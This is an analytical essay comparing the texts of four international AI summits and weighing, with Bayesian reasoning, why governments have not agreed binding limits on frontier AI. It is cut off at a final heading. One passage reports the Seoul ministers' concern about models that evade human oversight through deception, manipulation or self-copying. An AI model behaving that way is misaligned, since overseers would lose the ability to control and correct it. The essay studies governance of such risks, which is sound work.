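# What the Paris and New Delhi AI summits show about the prospects for binding international limits on AI

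## The four AI summits and what their texts asked of states

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK held the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India co-chaired the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next in 2027. Governments agreed a joint text at each summit. The first two texts dealt largely with severe harm from the most capable AI systems, while the Paris and New Delhi texts dealt mainly with access, economic benefit and adoption.

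The early texts repeatedly use the term frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies it to highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and to certain narrow systems that could also cause harm. Companies at Seoul later used nearly the same definition without the narrow systems. Both definitions are relative to the most advanced models at a given time, so the models they cover change. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, so anyone drafting a rule for frontier AI has to decide how to keep the rule up to date.

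Governments and companies can make promises about such models in several forms. In a declaration, governments set out shared views and intentions. A government that ignores its own declaration may suffer some embarrassment, but it breaks no law. In a voluntary commitment, companies publicly promise to behave in a certain way, and no authority penalises a company that breaks the promise or never makes it. In a treaty, states consent to obligations under international law, and other parties can hold them in breach. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, have a legal duty never to make or stockpile chemical weapons, and inspectors check their declared plants. A binding limit on frontier AI would likewise be a legal obligation on states to restrict the training or use of such models. The verbs are usually a good guide to which kind of text one is reading. Treaties use "shall"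 to set out what parties must do, whereas declarations use verbs such as "affirm", "recognise", "resolve" and "take note".

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It identified deliberate misuse and loss of control over systems that depart from human intent as sources of danger, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. It also called these risks inherently international and best handled through cooperation.

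The Bletchley Declaration warned of serious harm from AI, but a government could endorse all of it without taking on any new duty. Governments agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop "respective" risk-based policies, meaning each country would make its own. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. The participants also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, a phrase that would have fitted into the Paris text fifteen months later.

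On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China went a little further. In *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement published by the UK government, leaders of ten countries and the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together over testing.

### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' text at Seoul, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Its annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covers research cooperation. A day later, ministers issued the document that matters most for the prospects of binding limits.

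Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), including the United States and the UK. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to Access Partnership, a consultancy. Brazil and Ireland, which had been at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

Ministers at Seoul were more specific about danger than governments were at any other summit. They named two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human approval. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds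 at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, and to define the model capabilities that could pose such risks. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, in France.

A threshold in this sense is a level of capability or risk, agreed in advance, beyond which a model counts as a severe danger unless its developer has taken adequate precautions. Agreeing on thresholds does not itself restrict anyone, but a treaty restricting frontier AI would need something like them to fix when its obligations begin. Of everything that governments agreed at the four summits, the thresholds plan came closest to preparatory work for binding limits. It was also tentative, since ministers wrote only that they "plan to collaborate" and did not say what any state would do once a model crossed a threshold. The UK government described the plan more firmly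 in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that nations had "signed up to developing proposals".

The strictest promise at Seoul came from companies. The British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen firms had signed up to a set of pledges called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The rest were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. A Chinese company thus signed at a summit where the Chinese government did not. According to the copy in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the scheme works as follows:

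1. Each company assesses the risks of its frontier models across their life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and monitors how close its models are to them.
3. It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what process it will follow if a model reaches one.
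4. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company was also to publish a safety framework covering this by the French summit. The fourth step resembles a limit, and it is the only promise in the four summits' outcome documents to refrain from building a model. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and may revise its approach if it publicly explains the change. The commitments left some room for governments, since company thresholds were to take input from home governments "as appropriate" and align with international agreements to which those governments were party. If the ministers' plan had produced shared thresholds and states had adopted them, companies could have aligned their own thresholds with them.

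Many of the companies followed through, but not all. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later compared the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It counted twelve companies that had published one. Twenty had signed by then, so at least eight signatories had not.

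### Paris, February 2025

The French presidency released the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) on 11 February, with a list of signatories. The list has 58 numbered countries but includes Estonia twice, so 57 countries had signed that day. It also names fifteen organisations, including the UN, the European Commission, Hugging Face and Sciences Po. Other counts differ because countries joined later and because some writers include organisations. Climate Action, for instance, counted 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission.

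China signed at Paris, as did India, Japan, Canada and every EU member state. The United States and the United Kingdom did not. Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate explanation and that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would sign only what served its national interest.

The signatories' priorities were access to AI, openness and trust, innovation without market concentration, the future of work, environmental sustainability and international coordination. Some concrete initiatives accompanied these priorities: a platform for public-interest AI with nine founding countries, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The text devotes one paragraph to safety. In it the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their role in safety cooperation, wrote that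 they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and pledged to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity, the only risks they named. The text does not mention catastrophic harm, weapons or loss of human control, and it does not use the term "frontier AI".

The Paris text contains no threshold, no proposal for one and no reference to the Seoul ministers' plan. The ministers had spoken only of proposals "for consideration in advance of" the French summit, so officials could have exchanged drafts without publishing them. But governments did not return to the subject at New Delhi either, and the plan seems to have lapsed.

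Most of the governments behind the plan for thresholds later signed the Paris statement, which left the plan out. Of the 27 countries whose ministers made the plan in May 2024, 21 signed the statement nine months later, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The six that did not were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the United States. The 21 may still have wanted thresholds, since a government can sign a broad text that lacks something it sought. The lists of signatories also don't show whether drafters trimmed the safety language in the hope of an American signature.

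When EU member states approved the Paris statement by written procedure on 6 February, the Council recorded the item in *End of Written Procedure* (2025) as "Approval of an NBI", meaning a non-binding instrument. The drafters also noted that the statement, like those of previous summits, covered only civil uses of AI. These texts therefore excluded military AI, where governments might most want to be sure of each other's restraint.

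### New Delhi, February 2026

The New Delhi Declaration has the longest list of endorsers in the series. The latest version from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The UK endorsed the declaration, as did the United States and China, which had not both endorsed a summit text since Bletchley. Russia and Iran, which are on none of the earlier lists, also endorsed it.

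Press totals for the New Delhi declaration differ because more countries joined after the first reports. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) listed 86 countries and two organisations on 22 February, 88 in total. IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported on 24 February that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. An earlier official copy on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including Bangladesh but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia. The additions did not change the declaration's substance.

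The New Delhi declaration is about how to spread the benefits of AI. Its seven headings, which India as host had made the pillars of the summit, are access to computing resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear. In the passage closest to those subjects, on secure and trusted AI, the participants recognise the importance of security, of "industry-led voluntary measures", and of policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. The declaration does not name Bletchley, Seoul or Paris.

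The participants were careful about the New Delhi Declaration's legal force. The text uses "voluntary" ten times, applying the word to nearly every initiative, and the governments mostly just "take note of" or "recognize" these initiatives. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments.

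Companies also made promises at New Delhi, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere as participants, along with the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The first of the two commitments is to produce anonymised and aggregated insights into how people use AI, as IANS reported in *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The Indian IT ministry wanted these insights as evidence on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The second is to strengthen evaluations across languages and uses. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called this especially important for the Global South, the Free Press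 Journal reported in *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'* (2026).

The New Delhi commitments are reasonable things to ask of AI companies, but they have almost nothing to do with the Seoul commitments, despite the similar name and several shared signatories. The Indian government's account of them includes no threshold for severe risk and no undertaking to hold a model back. They did not cancel the Seoul commitments, and a company can be party to both.

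### What changed and what was never there

Singh et al., in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, describe the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to diffusion, adoption and development at New Delhi. That is broadly right, although the governments at Bletchley used the word "catastrophic" and never wrote of existential risk. The later turn towards benefits was sharp, but the governments had already written a good deal about opportunity and innovation in 2023.

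People who call this a retreat may mean that governments stopped writing about severe risk, that important states stopped signing, that promises became weaker, or that governments did not do what they had promised. The four summits do not follow the same pattern on every count. For example, the list of endorsers grew while the texts' focus moved away from danger. The United States and China both endorsed the texts at Bletchley and New Delhi, but only one of them did at Seoul and at Paris.

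No state undertook in any of the four texts to cap, license, inspect or halt the training or use of frontier AI, so the later texts did not retreat from any binding limit. The only binding law mentioned in the four texts already existed. The Seoul ministers affirmed that states should act consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, and the Paris signatories mentioned humanitarian and human rights law. The only promise to refrain from building something came from companies, on terms they set themselves. Between Seoul and Paris, governments dropped their plan to work out together which levels of risk are dangerous, along with the language they had used to discuss them. It is uncertain whether the plan would have led to binding limits, since ministers had attached no consequences to crossing a threshold and China had not joined.

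| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject matter** | Possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI, alongside its benefits | Severe risks in detail (weapons, evasion of human oversight), with innovation and inclusivity | Access, openness, jobs, energy; information integrity the only risk named | Access, adoption, skills, science; no mention of risk |
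| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU, with the US, UK and China | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU, with the US and UK, without China | 57 countries on the day, 61 in a later count, with China, without the US and UK | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency, with the US, UK and China |
| **Strength of commitment** | Non-binding declaration | Non-binding statements; voluntary company pledge not to build or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's own thresholds | Non-binding statement | Non-binding declaration; voluntary company pledges on usage data and multilingual evaluation |
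| **Follow-through on earlier promises** | None due | Governments met again as planned, with an interim scientific report on AI safety in hand | No thresholds from the ministers' plan; at least eight of twenty companies without a published framework by METR's later count | No return to the thresholds plan |

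## What each reading claims and what counts as evidence for it

Observers explain the retreat from severe risk between Seoul and Paris in three ways. Each is a claim about what would have happened if some condition had been different, so it helps to state that condition exactly.

The refusal reading is that the leading AI states, in practice the United States and China, would reject binding limits in any venue and under any likely US government. The venue reading is that the summits could not produce limits but another forum could. The administration reading is that the retreat came from the US administration that took office in January 2025 and would not have happened under another. To compare them, imagine changing either the forum or the US government and leaving everything else as it was:

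| | Another forum, same US administration | Same summits, another US government |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal reading** | No binding limits | No binding limits |
| **Venue reading** | Binding limits possible | No binding limits |
| **Administration reading** | Retreat happens anyway | No retreat; work on thresholds continues |

The administration reading attributes the retreat to the Trump administration, and it gives less reason to expect binding limits than the venue reading does. Another president might have kept the thresholds plan going for years without ever signing a treaty. So someone can consistently blame the Trump administration for what happened at Paris and also think that no US government would accept limits.

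People who hold the venue reading have different forums in mind. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), which the London think tank Chatham House published during the New Delhi summit, recommends smaller expert or regional gatherings whose results could later be taken up by larger meetings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence, proposes an agreement to halt the advance of AI capabilities, and writes in *The Coalition* that the United States and China would probably have to lead it. Only the second proposal is for a binding limit. Chatham House hopes for trust, technical standards and practical solutions, and describes a global AI treaty as "a distant dream". The success of its small gatherings would therefore be only weak evidence for the venue reading as defined here.

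### Where the readings overlap

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, used all three explanations in one RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025). On the host, he wrote that France rebranded the summit around innovation and economic opportunity. On the US administration, he cited a report in the Times that the US had stipulated that the Paris statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. He also thought the appetite for significant regulation had waned generally, and he recommended dedicated channels for security risks in place of the summits. These explanations are compatible, since a host with little interest in safety and a US government hostile to it can push in the same direction.

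Chatham House combines venue and refusal in a similar way. Its main complaint is that the summit is too crowded, but it adds that without Washington and Beijing many governance efforts are a "non-starter" in any setting. Britain's decision not to sign at Paris is hard to assign to a single reading. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* reports that a British minister denied the government had declined to sign in order to side with the United States. If he was right, the decision is little evidence of American influence, but if he was being diplomatic, it supports the administration reading.

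Overlap is awkward because odds make sense only between claims that exclude each other. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) treats mutual exclusivity as one of the points that social scientists who use this kind of reasoning needed clarified. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis* (Fairfield and Charman, 2025), a study of climate politics, deals with overlap by wording each rival explanation as a claim about what matters "first and foremost". Both causes can then operate in the same case, but only one can be the main cause.

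The readings are rival explanations of what mainly stands between governments and binding limits. Someone might put 50% on refusal, 30% on venue and 20% on administration. The 50% would mean that the person thinks refusal is 50% likely to be the main obstacle, not that it caused half the failure at Paris. A careful set of weights would also leave something for a fourth possibility, that a treaty needs both a new forum and a new US government.

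### Refusal at any level of danger, or at the level of 2025

"States will not accept limits" can mean two things. The strong version is that the leading AI states would refuse limits even if they became convinced that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. The weaker version is that they refused limits given how dangerous they thought AI was in 2025 and early 2026, which leaves open what they would do if they were more frightened.

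Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known argument for the strong version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over an opponent's nuclear forces. A government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand this advantage, and so will have a motive to race. He also warns of breakout, in which one party abandons an agreement and reaches superintelligence before the others can respond. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", though he allows a slim chance of a good enough agreement and says agreements would be unstable "at least in the early phase" if the race is tight. He also expects the United States to use a lead to enforce safety norms on other countries, as it did with nuclear non-proliferation.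 He nearly rules out a negotiated limit only between rivals who are close to level.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept his premises and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it, and whoever did control it would have so much power at home that liberal democracy would be unlikely to survive. On these premises a race is bad even for the winner. They therefore model the situation as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to race, so a reliable way of checking on the other side could be enough to prevent the race.

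This is a good reply to the claim that fear must always lead to racing, but a weaker one to the point about breakout, where it depends entirely on verification. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which is doubtful while companies sell versions of their most capable models to the public. Their argument also assumes that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. That is fair in a reply to people who assume the same, but real governments may not behave that way.

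How governments understand a danger may matter as much as how serious they think it is. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on work by Nathan Sears, who studied why states failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century. Sears argued that governments came to see those threats as matters of national security, to be met with military force and deterrence, more than as threats to humanity. If he is right, an alarming AI incident might push governments towards a treaty or towards a crash programme, depending on which view prevails.

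Many people who sound like believers in the strong version actually hold the weaker one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, wrote that hopes for international coordination on existential risk were "utterly collapsing". Near the end of the same post, he said that he did not think all future cooperation was dead, and that people would have to confront the situation as capabilities advanced. Ó hÉigeartaigh similarly suggested in his RUSI commentary that a major security incident might make governments take the risks more seriously. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an opinion piece for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, quotes Donald Trump saying that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", but still holds that cooperation is possible. The copy on the Asia Research Institute's website argues that a shared perception of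 threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. Its examples of recent agreements are a UN convention on cybercrime and a treaty on ocean conservation. These are only mild encouragement, because neither required a great power to give up a technology that it thought would decide its security.

### The likelihood ratio

It is tempting to go through the summit record looking for events that fit one's preferred reading. But an event can fit a reading perfectly well and still be no evidence for it, if the event fits the other readings equally well. What matters is how much more probable the event is if one reading is true than if another is. That number is the likelihood ratio, and Fairfield and Charman give the rule for using it:

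posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, for two readings A and B and an observation E:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

The prior odds are how much more plausible one finds A than B before observing E, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. Suppose A and B seem equally plausible, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. If E had a 60% chance of happening under A and a 20% chance under B, the likelihood ratio is 3 and the posterior odds are 3 to 1. That is a 75% chance of A if A and B are the only possibilities. If E had a 90% chance under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however well E fits A.

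Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They compare two theories of why countries act on climate change. The first is that countries act when others do and hold back when others shirk. The second is that domestic interests and parties decide. John Howard's government in Australia resisted ratifying the treaty and pointed out that the United States was not taking part. Fairfield and Charman think this favours the first theory only weakly to moderately, because a pro-business government that opposed the treaty for domestic reasons might have given the same excuse. In 2007 a Labor government won power and ratified the treaty, although the United States was still outside it. Fairfield and Charman count that as strong evidence for the second theory, because it would be quite surprising if the first were true.

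The reasons governments give at AI summits deserve the same caution. The British prime minister's office said the Paris text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. A government could have said this because it wanted stronger safety language or because it wanted to stay close to Washington. The Australian case also shows that a change of government can reverse a decision on a treaty, and any claim about what will happen "under any likely US government" has to account for that. The comparison is limited, though, because Australia was a minor party to Kyoto and the United States would be a principal party to any AI treaty.

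These judgements are subjective, as Fairfield and Charman admit. Two people who agree on a likelihood ratio can still reach very different conclusions if their prior beliefs were very different. Comparing likelihood ratios at least shows which part of a disagreement is about the evidence.

### How surprising was the Paris declaration?

How probable was a declaration as weak as the one at Paris under each reading?

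A weak declaration from the Paris summit was almost certain if the leading states would refuse limits anywhere. It was also very likely if the summits were the wrong venue, because the host sets the agenda and the French government wanted a summit about investment and adoption. It was likely, too, if the new US administration was to blame. The administration was three weeks old when the summit opened, and Vice President JD Vance went there to warn against "excessive regulation", as DW (2025) reported.

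Suppose the probability of a weak declaration was 95% under the refusal reading, 90% under venue and 85% under administration. The likelihood ratio between refusal and administration is then 95/85, or about 1.1, which would move someone who found the two equally plausible from 50% to about 53% for refusal. The ratio between the two versions of refusal is even closer to 1, since both imply the same behaviour from governments that are not very worried. So the weak declaration, which people cite more than anything else about Paris, hardly helps to choose between explanations of it.

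In May 2024 the Seoul ministers already called the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", in a passage that Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) quotes. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the change of name as the clearest sign of the move from safety to adoption. The name predates the US election by about six months, so the new administration cannot have caused it. This timing is what one would expect on the venue reading and is somewhat hard to explain on the administration reading.

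Transformer, a news site about AI, also published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025, ten days after the administration took office. The draft already lacked thresholds and any mention of catastrophic harm. This again points towards the host, although American officials had had time to make demands. The demands that the Times reported would support the administration reading if they shaped the text. But the draft included an observatory on AI's energy use and several references to the UN, and the observatory stayed in the final statement. France apparently did not give the Americans everything they wanted, and the United States did not sign.

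### Nobody proposed a limit

None of the declarations at the four summits proposed a binding limit, so the United States did not reject one at Paris. The summits therefore barely tested whether states would accept binding limits, which weakens any confident conclusion people draw from them, whether hopeful or gloomy.

Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, an opinion piece in Arab News, argues that Washington rejected the Paris statement because it could lead to supranational constraints, and endorsed the New Delhi declaration because it was voluntary. He sees a stable US policy of avoiding binding rules. He may be right about the policy, but the two texts are poor evidence for it, because both were non-binding. The closest the leaked Paris draft came to supranational constraints was to reaffirm a commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance, under a compact that the UN General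 Assembly had already adopted. The US might have objected to that, or to the language on inclusion and sustainability, which Transformer's sources expected to be the problem.

Nobody proposed a limit, but that silence is about as probable on the venue reading as on the refusal reading, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1. Diplomats avoid proposals they expect to fail, which makes the silence some evidence for refusal. But French officials who wanted to attract investment would have kept quiet about limits whatever they expected from Washington.

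The summits did test whether governments would keep discussing severe risk in texts that committed them to almost nothing, and at Paris they stopped. A government that won't write "severe risk" in a declaration seems unlikely to accept legal duties based on it, so Paris is some evidence that a treaty is unlikely, though it does little to explain why.

### The symmetry argument

At Bletchley and Seoul, as at Paris and New Delhi, the texts were voluntary, the hosts chose the subject and nobody proposed a limit. Anyone who concludes from this that Paris and New Delhi are no evidence against a treaty must also accept that Bletchley and Seoul were little evidence for one.

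Many people took the early summits as evidence of progress toward binding limits. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after Bletchley that future summits should maintain momentum and move towards binding commitments. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected after Paris, Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, lamented the loss of "strong momentum" from Bletchley and Seoul. People who counted the first two summits as progress were consistent if they then counted Paris as a loss, as Wildeford did, but not if they dismissed it as a French investment fair.

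The argument resembles a result in probability theory that LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* sets out. If seeing something would raise your confidence in a claim, then not seeing it must lower your confidence. The average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the belief you started with:

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

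An early commitment and a later refusal need not count equally as evidence, as the formula shows. Suppose that in 2023 someone gave a treaty a 10% chance, and gave a 20% chance that the United States and China would both endorse a text about catastrophic harm. If the endorsement would raise the chance of a treaty to 18%, its absence should lower it to 8%. The unlikely endorsement would raise this person's estimate by eight percentage points, while its more likely absence would lower it by only two.

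The formula also applies only to an event and its own absence. Bletchley and Paris were separate events, so probability theory doesn't require them to carry equal weight. The symmetry argument depends on the further premise that the two declarations were the same kind of evidence, which a person can reasonably deny.

But unequal weights don't always favour the optimist. How far people should change their views depends on how surprised they are, and Paris most surprised those who had hoped for the most from Bletchley. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in his RUSI piece that the AI safety community had expected the organisers to respect the process begun there, and that "they were wrong". By the formula, these people should have changed their views the most after Paris.

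A government that would never accept limits could still endorse the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no obligations. If governments open to limits would endorse such a text 95% of the time, and governments closed to them 80% of the time, an endorsement has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in favor of openness. A refusal would normally be stronger evidence of a government's position. But the two best-known refusals at Paris are hard to interpret, because the Americans may have objected to passages unrelated to limits, and the British said the text did not go far enough on security.

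So the reply is partly right. Bletchley can count as stronger evidence than Paris, but the reason has to be specific to Bletchley, such as China and the United States endorsing the same warning there. The host's choices and the voluntary wording can't justify the difference, because they apply to both summits. China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi text too, but this is weaker evidence because the text left out risk altogether, so even a government determined to refuse every limit would have had no reason to reject it.

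## The reading that states will not accept limits on frontier AI

The usual argument for the refusal reading starts from the rivalry between the United States and China and treats the summits as confirmation. It has four premises:

1. The leading AI states expect large military and economic gains from frontier AI.
2. Each fears that the other would cheat on an agreement or use it to catch up.
3. Other states want access to AI, and investment in it, more than they want restraint.
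4. Governments revealed these preferences at the summits.

If the premises about gains and cheating are true, the two countries would refuse limits even if there had been no AI summits. The Paris summit therefore matters less to the argument than people who cite it tend to assume.

### What the leading states would give up

McBride and Thierer (2025) set out most of this case in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, published twelve days before the Paris summit opened. Keegan McBride lectures at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a US think tank. They start from the American lead in AI and argue that whoever controls the technology and its supply chains will gain strategic advantages, so it would be "foolish" for the United States to accept formally binding constraints.

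Commentators' opinions are weak evidence of what governments want, but American policy before 2025 supports the same reading. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts how the Biden administration expanded controls on chip exports to hold back Chinese AI. In autumn 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that outperforms the best human minds at every task. Both came before Donald Trump returned to office, which supports the claim that any likely US government would want to stay ahead in AI.

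A government that wants its rival held back can still accept some limits on itself. The Biden administration, for example, agreed with Xi Jinping to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions, although this was a smaller concession than a cap on training would be.

McBride and Thierer have less evidence of what Beijing expects from frontier AI. They point mainly to Chinese investment abroad in telecommunications networks, data centres and cloud services. That investment shows that China wants markets and influence over how other countries use AI, but not how much its leaders would risk to build superintelligence first.

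### Cheating and catching up

The fear that a rival will cheat comes partly from the difficulty of inspection. McBride and Thierer argue that inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons programmes because the components are scarce, expensive or hard to move. Checking an AI agreement, they write, would require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which companies and governments are very unlikely to grant. They note that companies refused to give the first government AI safety institutes early access to their models.

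Those refusals came under voluntary arrangements, whereas a treaty would oblige governments to compel access. Inspectors might need to see less than McBride and Thierer suppose. Under a limit on the size of training runs, they would mostly need to know where the chips are and how developers are using them. But as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power, governments would have to keep lowering the cap and looking for smaller sites, which are harder to find.

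Better inspection would not ease a leading state's fear that a rival will catch up. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China, and both agree to stop at the same level of capability. Even if neither cheats, China reaches that level a year later and the American lead is gone. The leader gives up more than the follower under an equal limit, so it has a reason to refuse one even with perfect verification, unless the danger is great enough or the follower offers something in return.

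Some people who want a pause propose making it conditional. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause. In his plan, the heads of AI companies first agree to stop if the others do, then the United States and China make the same promise, and an international pause follows. No country has to stop alone, which answers the objection that restraint would immediately hand victory to a rival. But a country could still cheat after the pause began, and the leader would still lose some of its lead.

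### Access and investment

Governments outside the two leading states have mostly asked for a share of AI. Fortune reported that many people hoped the New Delhi summit would stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of the benefits. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, participants called affordable access to AI resources critical for countries that want to develop and use the technology, and took note of a voluntary charter on spreading it more widely. The Hans India's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* describes the text as an effort to bridge the priorities of advanced AI economies and developing countries seeking access.

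In Paris the attraction was investment. Investors had announced $112 billion for French AI, including $20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield, according to Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). France also had an AI developer to protect, Mistral. Kraus describes how the French government proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about eighteen months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, the former digital minister Cédric O, warned that heavy compliance costs could kill the company.

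Governments can want access to AI without wanting an unlimited frontier, however. Most of those that signed at New Delhi have no company near the frontier, so a cap on the largest training runs would do them little direct harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the terms of the halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. The halt would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research, but people would keep access to current, safe applications. A government that mainly wants today's AI in its schools and hospitals could accept those terms.

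Limits on frontier AI would conflict with wider access to AI over chips. Under some proposals, members would stop exporting advanced AI hardware to countries outside the agreement, so that nobody could move a dangerous project there. A country that wants its own large data centres would have to accept inspections or go without. Interest in access therefore explains why a summit with ninety participating states would be reluctant to discuss limits, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Washington and Beijing would accept them.

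### What governments revealed at the summits

After Paris, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the "dream seems to be dead", referring to the hope that later summits would build on Bletchley. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* declared that Paris had left no doubt that governments were not committed to addressing AI risks.

The same article in Transformer ends by calling for meaningful international agreements because countries face a "collective action" problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason to act alone. Governments in that position may well accept limits if they can trust each other to keep them, so the article is closer to the venue reading than its opening suggests. McBride and Thierer, who do think binding agreements are hopeless, published their article before the summit. They even expected the organisers to start advancing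 more binding requirements, which didn't happen.

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. The method works only for options that people actually had. Some governments' choices at Paris could show that they would rather discuss investment than severe risk. But nobody proposed a limit, so those choices could not show whether any government would accept a cap on training if its rivals did too.

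### Why Britain did not sign

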